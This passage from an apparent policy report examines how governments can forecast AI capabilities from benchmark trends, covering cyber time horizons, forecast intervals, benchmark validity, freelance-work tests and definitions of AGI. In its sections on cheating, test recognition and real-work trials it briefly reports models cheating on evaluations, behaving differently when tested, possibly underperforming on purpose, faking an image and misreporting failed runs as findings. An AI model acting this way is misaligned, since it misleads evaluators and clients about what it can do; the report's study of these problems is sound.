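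The estimate was out of date within two months. In February 2026, AISI calculated internally that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both performed far above even this faster trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a new trend.

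A one-hour horizon needs about 5.3 doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take 42 months at the December rate and 25 months at the February rate. Faster progress explains only part of that change. The later estimate starts in late 2024 and leaves out the slower years before it. AISI had also relied on experts' guesses of how long each task takes a person, but by May it had timed people on over a third of the tasks. Still, two new models were well above the trend line, which is good evidence that the December estimate of eight months per doubling was too slow.

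The suite was also running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI therefore can't tell how quickly either model's success rate would fall on longer tasks.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one of these, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI had already reported on. Plotting each model once, at its release date, can therefore miss progress between versions.

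### How far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a composite index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A government relying on the line would have expected Mythos Preview's abilities in about November 2026 instead of April.

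This finding mainly concerns exploiting known flaws, and the evidence on discovering flaws is weaker. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities found among 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits to selected organisations to look for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

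In August, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, like Mythos Preview, was far above the earlier cyber trend. One exceptional model could be a fluke, but two developers making similar leaps within months suggests that the old trend line no longer described the frontier.

### Where the errors come from

The doubling time estimated from a trend line depends heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times from largely the same data, depending on the first year included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar pattern in a study by Lyptus Research, which timed ten security professionals on hacking tasks.

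| Trend | Starting date | Doubling time | Time for 5.3 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software | 2019 | 196 days | 34 months |
| METR, software | 2023 | 131 days | 23 months |
| METR, software | 2024 | 89 days | 15 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | 2019 | 9.8 months | 52 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | 2024 | 5.7 months | 30 months |
| AISI, cyber | Early 2023 | 8 months | 42 months |
| AISI, cyber | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 25 months |

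In every case, the later start gives the faster trend. If progress sped up around 2024, the recent figures are the better guide, but they rest on fewer models, so one unusual model can skew the trend. When AISI left out one model at a time to check for this, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At that rate, 5.3 doublings would take 22 to 27 months. This suggests that the estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, but the check does not test whether a different set of tasks would give the same answer.

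Changing the test tasks can affect a trend line as much as changing the models. For trend lines starting in 2024, METR's doubling time was 109 days on its old tests and 89 days on the new ones. The new tests made the line steeper by lowering the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. It could re-estimate the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

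Evaluators usually plot only the best models. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so the frontier can appear to rise simply because more companies are competing. The trend also depends on whether the best models are chosen from one developer or from all of them. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam calculated that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all developers, because Anthropic had previously been behind OpenAI. Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful. Naam's calculation concerned general capability, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's finding on exploits.

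A ceiling on task length makes the newest points the least reliable, even though they have the most influence on a forecast. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in task lengths could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 60%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 30% cut would make a forecast date about two months later, and a 60% cut would make it nearly six months later. Understanding AI reported that METR staff urged people not to read too much into the Opus 4.6 result.

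The computing power allowed per attempt affects both the level and the slope of a trend line. AISI normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million increased the best models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at AISI's February rate. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

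AISI keeps the computing limit low because, with no limit, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. But attackers or employers may use more computing than the published trend assumes. The effect of extra computing also varies by field. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, and AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. A labour department should therefore measure the effect separately for programming and, say, customer letters.

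Cheating can push scores up too. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models are better at cheating, and evaluators miss some cases, the trend line will be too steep.

### Will the doubling time stay the same?

All of these errors concern the past. A forecast also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and the main reason to doubt this is that AI now helps build better AI. The table shows how much a changing doubling time would affect a forecast over 5.3 doublings.

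| Doubling time at the start | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | No change | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 17 months | 21 months | 26 months |
| 7 months | 30 months | 37 months | 46 months |

Whether the doubling time is four or seven months matters more here than whether the trend is steady or modestly accelerating. Over ten or more doublings, the acceleration would matter much more.

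METR's method favours a steady trend because an exponential curve fitted its early data best. METR rejects an S-shaped curve for the horizon because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve gives very little indication of where it will level off. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the estimate of past growth, since the doubling time barely changed. But the reanalysis tested whether METR had measured task lengths well enough, which has little bearing on whether the same growth will continue. METR's own figures for 2024 and 2025 are also hard to reconcile with one constant growth rate since 2019.

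The case for acceleration got much stronger in November 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

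Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. If METR is right, this looks like another forecast that was too slow, although their 2025 forecasts had been too fast. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

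A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence that newer models are more useful for research, but the pilot had only one task, and speeding up a programmer does not speed up a whole laboratory by the same amount.

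The evidence from Anthropic is hard to check. The company redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's published graph with different selections of models. A one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted quite well. That acceleration is smaller than a doubling, and only part of it would be due to AI's help with research.

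In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner, and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without causing a shortage of computing power for experiments, which contradicts the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, when AI can propose far more experiments than a company has the computing power to run.

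Others expect a slowdown, or think the trend was never as fast outside the tests. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The predicted slowdown is based on the limits to scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could scale this up very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budgets, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

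This is a good argument because it includes a cause and a date. Evidence from the first half of 2026 is against a slowdown, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the cyber trend. But the predicted period lasts until the end of 2027, and faster research could hide the effect if both happened at once.

Naam argues from companies' internal data instead. He estimates that extrapolating the trend gives a frontier model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times what OpenAI observed in its own work, which implies an observed horizon of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Four months is short, and some of the tasks OpenAI's staff gave AI may have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. But data like these are a valuable check, because the trend in tests could continue for years while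 progress at work followed a different one.

On balance, the recent doubling time is a better basis for a central forecast than the average since 2019, because several groups using different tasks have found faster growth since 2024. Further acceleration is much less certain, since the best evidence comes from one company and outsiders cannot see most of that evidence.

### From a doubling time to an interval

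Suppose a government wants to know when AI will have a 40-hour horizon on bookkeeping tasks, and its latest tests put the horizon at one hour. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that the horizon's doubling time will be between four and seven months. At those two rates, the horizon would reach 40 hours in 21 to 37 months.

That range is based on a horizon of exactly one hour. If the true horizon could easily be half or double that, AI needs between 4.3 and 6.3 doublings. Combining the fewest doublings with the shortest doubling time, and the most with the longest, gives 17 to 44 months. That is too wide for an 80% interval, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

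A simulation handles this better:

1. Draw a doubling time at random, with an 80% chance that it is between four and seven months.
2. Draw a current horizon at random, with an 80% chance that it is between half an hour and two hours.
3. Multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings needed to reach 40 hours.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then discard the earliest 10% of results and the latest 10%.

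The result is about 20 to 40 months, with a middle estimate of 28. Resampling the models used to fit the line would give a narrower interval but would leave out changes in the trend, which have caused most of the large errors so far. The range of doubling times should therefore be based partly on past forecasting errors. A cautious forecaster might also include some chance of a sudden jump. Another seven-month jump like Mythos Preview's would bring the early end forward from 20 months to 13.

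### How much warning is left

The government can't use all of that time, because it learns about each model late and needs time to act:

warning time = time until AI reaches the target − testing delay − policy delay

The forecast starts from the latest model's release date, so testing that model uses up part of the forecast period. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and longer when something breaks. A national evaluation that uses professionals to grade the work could easily take three months. If it does, and setting up a retraining programme for bookkeepers takes another 18 months, the programme would be ready 21 months into the forecast.

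| Forecast | AI reaches the target | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 months | −1 month |
| Middle | 28 months | 7 months |
| Late | 40 months | 19 months |

A negative number means that the programme would open after AI had reached the target. Employers will take time to adopt the new systems, so most bookkeepers would have longer than this. Attackers can adopt them without going through a procurement process, so the same calculation is more urgent for cybersecurity.

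Restrictions on access can give cyber agencies some more time. Anthropic and OpenAI limit who can use their models' strongest hacking abilities, but no one can do that once a similar model's weights are free to download. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when tested in mid-2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. An agency could add the current gap to its warning time, as long as it kept checking whether the gap was still shrinking.

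### What to do with a wide interval

A range of 20 to 40 months is no use for announcing the year in which bookkeeping will change, but it can still tell a government when to start preparing. The calculation can be turned round to find the horizon at which work has to begin:

starting horizon = target ÷ 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

With a target of 40 hours and a total delay of 21 months, the government in the example would have to start when the horizon is about one hour if it doubles every four months, or five hours if it doubles every seven. The horizon is already one hour, so the government should probably begin the slow and cheap parts now, such as designing courses and finding colleges to teach them. Paying for thousands of places is expensive and should probably wait until the horizon passes a level the government has announced in advance.

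When the government should start retraining bookkeepers depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. Starting a year too soon would leave some classrooms half empty, while starting a year too late could leave many bookkeepers without help when they lose their jobs. If the second mistake is much worse, the government should plan for a date near the early end of the forecast interval.

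Some measures are worth taking whatever the doubling time. AISI advises British firms to invest in strong security baselines now, without telling them when AI will reach a particular level of hacking ability. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from a US think tank, cites a UK government estimate that cyber capabilities are doubling every four months and calls for urgent action. If the doubling time were eight months instead, the case for urgency would be somewhat weaker, but firms would still need to fix their software.

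A government can also pay to narrow the interval. In the bookkeeping example, most of the uncertainty is about the future doubling time, so the money is better spent testing every major new model promptly and recalculating the date each time. Longer tests and more timings of human workers would reduce the uncertainty about the current horizon, but even knowing that figure exactly would only narrow the range from about 20–40 months to 21–37.

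## Whether a high score means AI can do the work

An accurate forecast of a test score is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Suppose an AI system scores 90% on an insurer's test of "claims handling", in which it reads a file about a burst pipe and works out how much to pay. The score is good evidence that the system can calculate a payment from a complete file, but much weaker evidence that it can handle claims, because a claims handler also has to chase missing receipts, send out a surveyor, notice fraud and deal with complaints.

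### What each score can support

*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes three steps for limiting claims about AI to what a benchmark tested.

1. Define the work activity. "Insurance" is too broad and "answering questions about documents" is too narrow. Hua and colleagues prefer something in between, such as inspection, which means checking something against rules or standards. They derived 18 activities of this kind from O*NET.
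2. Specify the tested setting. Designers should report which materials and tools the system gets, what it may decide for itself and which stage of the work it enters. If the claim file contains only relevant documents, a high score is poor evidence that the system can find them.
3. Score the work product, including whatever the next person needs. For the burst pipe, that means the payment plus a record of the evidence and assumptions, so that a manager can approve it.

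The "supported claim" is the strongest claim that still holds after these steps. The table shows this approach applied to one task from each of three benchmarks. These include OfficeQA Pro, which tests analysis of old US Treasury bulletins, and APEX-SWE, which tests software engineering.

| Benchmark | Task | What the grading covers | What a good score supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
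| GDPval | Create a tool for assessing the risk of federal grant applicants | The finished tool, compared with an expert's | AI can produce a specified compliance document | Use in a real grant review, with approvals and an audit trail |
| OfficeQA Pro | Compare defence spending in 1940 and 1953, adjusted for inflation | The final number | AI can find and analyse figures in these records | A memo or table of evidence that a colleague could check |
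| APEX-SWE | Write a program that uploads a file to simulated cloud storage | Whether the program runs and the file arrives | AI can complete a specified task in a test environment | Security review, deployment and maintenance |

The OfficeQA Pro task is the cheapest to grade and the furthest from a finished piece of work, which is a common trade-off.

This approach makes a good checklist, but an evaluator can't use it to judge how much the missing parts matter. A model that designs excellent risk tools might also handle approvals well. Hua and colleagues accept that claims about AI in the workplace need evidence from the workplace. A labour department would also have to add routine clerical tasks to the list of activities, because Hua and colleagues screened them out and they are among the tasks AI seems most likely to take over.

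### Leaked questions and practice for the test

Contamination is the best-known reason for a misleading score. Suppose a model can do 60% of the items on a 100-item claims test without having seen them, but 20 of the 100 have leaked into its training data. If it gets those 20 right and 60% of the rest, it will score 68%.

An evaluator can keep the items private, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The alternative is to write new items and compare scores on the old and new ones. To distinguish that eight-point gap from luck, the evaluator would need at least 300 old items and 300 new ones of the same difficulty. At TheAgentCompany's price of nearly $6,000 per task, the new ones would cost about $1.7 million.

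Epoch AI made a similar comparison with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that is nearly a decade old and that models have a lot of information about. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the hardest setting, compared with 35% in the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players also win more often on it, about 95% of the time instead of an estimated 85%. The odds of winning are roughly three times as high in the sequel for both Astra and top human players, so having less information about the newer game seems to have hurt Astra's performance only a little.

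Even without a leak, developers can raise a score by training a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the test. A model that practises on varied insurance claims may also get better at real ones, but its score will probably rise faster than its ability in the rest of the job. To detect this, an evaluator could keep some whole types of task secret, such as disputes between two insurers, and compare progress on them with progress on the types that developers know about. The public would then have to trust tests that nobody outside the evaluator can see.

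### Tests that are too easy or too tidy

Some well-known benchmarks are already saturated. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Later models have little room to improve on these scores, so their trend lines on these benchmarks will be flat however fast AI advances.

The remedy is to write harder items, which tend to take longer to write, grade and time people on. Hard items also need careful checking, because a question can look difficult when its answer key is wrong. In October 2026, Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks and found three flawed. It had too little information to judge four others.

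A test can also be too tidy to show whether AI can do the work. Epoch AI argued in February that real work is messy, but benchmarks have to use clean, closed tasks so that evaluators can run them quickly and regularly. For example, an insurance claim file in a test might have every document in order, while a real one might include photographs of the wrong kitchen and an email that contradicts the claim form.

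Evaluators can include the messiness of real work in their tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes how professionals did this for APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law. They built sets of files and applications, many of them irrelevant to the task. Building these sets takes more expert time than writing a tidy prompt. It probably also makes grading harder, since two experienced claims handlers may disagree about which of two contradictory documents to believe.

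### Weak set-ups and models that recognise a test

Most of these problems make AI look better than it is, but a poor set-up can make it look worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives an extreme example from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Claude Fable 5 scored 93% and ranked second when another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures instead, it scored 56% and ranked 94th.

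The right figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The lower one describes what a customer gets from Fable 5 alone, while the higher one describes a product made of two models. Neither measures Fable 5's scientific knowledge on its own. That would require a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can provide. For most office work, refusals are less of a problem than too little time or missing software. Evaluators can allow more time and supply the software, but this costs more.

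Models can also detect when they are being tested. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, compare the risk to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the vehicle ran. Unlike the cars, a model can do this without anyone programming it to. A model might check an insurance claim more carefully when the task appears to be graded, and the insurer would then get worse work than the score suggested.

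Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, and can compare the model's answers with a sample of its output from ordinary use. Both require access to private documents, and removing the names from a claim file may make it look artificial again. A model might also deliberately underperform, which would make its score too low. Evaluators can look for unexplained gaps between its scores on similar tasks, but they can't rule this out.

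### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

A more direct test of whether AI can do a job is to give it the work and apply the employer's usual standards. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried this with three tasks from the group's own work, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and the AI failed all three.

- Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong.
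- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many errors after about forty comments that the researcher would have preferred to start again.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied most of an article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes.

The researcher gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026. The dates by which the researcher gave it a 50% chance ranged from late 2027 to early 2029.

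In October, the group published a larger test in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. At 65%, the work on every task would have needed revision or been unusable.

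One of Astra's mistakes illustrates why a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is two-thirds of the way to automating the work. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Such an experiment could satisfy many items on a rubric and still do more harm than good to a colleague who believed it.

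In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's composite index.

These results are strong evidence that an AI system can score high on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would reject. They are weaker evidence about jobs in general, because they come from one small research organisation that wrote the tasks and set the standard. The February and October tests also used different tasks, so the change between them is not a trend.

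The clearest sign of progress is a task that evaluators removed because AI could already do it. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. But if evaluators drop each task as AI masters it, the average score could stay at 65% while AI takes over most of the work. A public body should keep mastered tasks in the total, or at least publish how many it has removed.

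### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different stone, and a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to match a recorded voiceover.

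Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a brief, a price and a finished product. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Graders compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

| Best or notable result | Automation rate |
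|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026. Newer models have come out since. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, the figure first announced. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that Fable 5 had attempted only 218 projects at that point because US export controls had interrupted the test. The testers have probably finished the rest, since 16.1% is 35 projects out of 218 and 15.8% is 38 out of 240.

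A sixfold increase in less than a year is very fast, but some of it may come from a better set-up. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until the agent approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety reasonably wanted to avoid underestimating the models, but it would have to rerun the older ones under the new conditions to measure how much of the increase came from the models themselves.

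The result is also less impressive commercially than it sounds. By the expected-cost formula for trying AI first, if AI has a 15.8% chance of completing a $200 project, the client saves money only if the attempt and review together cost less than about $32. Fable 5's spending limit was $150 per project. For the average project, worth about $600, the break-even cost is about $95, assuming that AI succeeds equally often on expensive projects.

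Three graders judge each project by majority vote, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among them. Much of that could be chance, because two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects, the best automation rate at launch, would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will be more informative as the automation rate rises.

AI graders did much worse. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the malformed 3D model. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so a government could use such a judge to compare models but not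 to estimate how much work they can do.

Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Models finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. This is more evidence that a time horizon based on software tasks is a poor guide to other work.

### Why tasks do not add up to a job

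Even with a perfect success rate for every task, an evaluator could misjudge the whole job, because tasks depend on one another. Suppose the burst-pipe claim takes 20 steps, from opening the file to sending the money, and AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake spoils the claim and the mistakes are independent, then:

chance of handling the whole claim = 0.95^20 ≈ 36%

The natural reply is that an agent can check its work and try again, like the agents in the Remote Labor Index. Suppose a checker reviews every step and catches some of the mistakes, and the agent then gets one more attempt with the same 95% chance of success. The formula for each step becomes:

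chance of getting a step right = 0.95 + 0.05 × share of mistakes caught × 0.95

| Mistakes the checker catches | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of handling the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

Checking can therefore recover most of the loss with little extra work, since the agent would have to repeat only about one step per claim. This reply is convincing when mistakes are easy to spot, such as a payment above the policy's limit, but weaker when the agent has misunderstood something, because a second attempt will often go wrong in the same way. If second attempts succeed only half the time, a checker that catches 80% of mistakes raises the chance of handling the claim to 54%, instead of 79%.

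An AI checker may also miss too much. In the Remote Labor Index, people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the automated judge passed. The Center for AI Safety says the critic agent improved results in practice, but it doesn't say by how much.

However, assuming that mistakes are independent may be too pessimistic. Suppose 80% of claims are simple, with a 99% success rate per step, and the rest are difficult, with a 79% rate. The average rate per step is still 95%, but AI would now handle 66% of all claims without a mistake, though almost none of the difficult ones. An insurer that could tell the two kinds apart might automate most of its claims and still need people for the rest. An evaluator has to test whole claims as well as single steps to find out which situation applies.

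Work also changes as AI takes over parts of it. Epoch AI's staff used to prepare for podcasts by writing questions in advance. If AI does that better, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Forecasters who treat a job as a fixed list of its current tasks will therefore tend to predict its automation too early. But the new hard parts may require fewer people than the old ones, so many workers can lose their jobs even if the occupation lasts longer than forecast.

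### How far a government tester escapes the industry's influence

Gasser and colleagues argue that better benchmarks can't solve these problems permanently, because the AI industry influences how it is measured. Developers compete on test scores, so once they know how evaluators will judge them, they optimise for the score instead of the ability it is meant to measure. When evaluators replace the test, developers adapt to the new one. The economist Charles Goodhart described the same pattern in monetary policy in 1975. Test material can also get into training data by accident, as OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed had happened with parts of several standard benchmarks.

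This is a good account of public leaderboards, but Gasser and colleagues overstate how automatic the process is. They write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is still going on, though a finished model does not normally change when somebody tests it. Adaptation happens when a developer uses the results, or similar tasks, to train the next model. An evaluator can therefore slow adaptation considerably by keeping both the items and the detailed results from developers.

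A government tester is in a better position than most to do this. It doesn't sell AI, so it has no commercial reason to choose flattering tests, and it can test occupations that no AI company cares about. But it still depends on the industry. When it tests a model that it can't run itself, its private test items pass through a company's servers. It may buy tests and hire graders from firms like Mercor and Surge AI, whose main customers are AI developers. It needs the developers' goodwill to test models before release. And if ministers start quoting its score, companies will want to do well on it.

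Governments have interests too. A ministry that promotes the national AI industry might prefer high scores for domestic models, while a department that wants money for retraining might prefer alarming ones. Gasser and colleagues recommend several evaluators with different incentives. For the insurance test, a government could fund one group chosen by insurers and another chosen by their employees' union, and publish both results. This would roughly double the cost, but a large disagreement between the results would be a useful warning.

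They also recommend sunset clauses, under which a benchmark expires unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. The best evidence for renewing a benchmark would come from regularly comparing its scores with results in real work. If scores on the claims test rose from 70% to 90% over two years, but the share of AI decisions that insurers accepted unchanged stayed at 40%, the government should stop using the test to forecast automation. Insurers would have to record what their staff corrected, and a government would probably have to pay them or legally require them to share the data.

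## Whether passing every test would show general intelligence

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If that definition is right, a national evaluation built from economic tasks is close to a direct test for AGI, and a system that outperformed people on a fair sample of the economy's work would qualify almost automatically. But with a low pass mark, a system could pass without meeting the definition. Its work might be barely acceptable to an employer and no better than an experienced employee's, or it might need someone to collect its files and check its results, in which case it would not be highly autonomous.

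### Four definitions of general intelligence

Other researchers define AGI without mentioning paid work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of how people's scores on different mental tests are related, and gives each 10% of the total score. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. The paper separates AGI from economically valuable AI because a narrow product like the iPhone can also generate billions of dollars.

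Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework rates AI systems on performance and breadth. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) says a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats systems as either narrow or general, and they prefer five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these degrees depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Such a scale would suit a national evaluation, which has to calculate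 its coverage anyway.

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small games without instructions, and a system scores well by working out the rules and winning in few moves.

| Definition | What it measures | Would passing every work test satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work | Yes, if the system outperformed people and worked alone |
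| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Not necessarily, since the tests might not require all ten |
| DeepMind's levels | Performance and breadth on non-physical tasks | Largely, if the tests included learning new skills |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Efficiency at learning any human skill | Not necessarily, since the system might have practised every task in training |

A system can do very well by one definition of general intelligence and poorly by another. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up, but in October it met only 65% of the requirements in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

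### The argument from a random sample

Suppose that after a developer finishes a system, an evaluator draws 300 tasks at random from all the paid work in a country, such as reconciling a hotel's accounts, planning a delivery route and drafting a reply to a grievance. If the system passes all 300, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and memory cannot explain the result if the tasks are new. The developer might have given the system a separate trick for each task, but without knowing which tasks would be drawn, it would have needed tricks for nearly all the work in the economy. The best remaining explanation is that the system has abilities that carry over from one kind of work to another. An employer would conclude the same about a temp who did well in 300 randomly chosen jobs.

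The statistics are simple:

chance of passing every task = (1 − failure rate)^number of tasks

A system that fails 1% of all such tasks has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 in a row. A higher failure rate would make a perfect record even less likely, so after 300 passes the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any perfect record, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks.

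| Tasks | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

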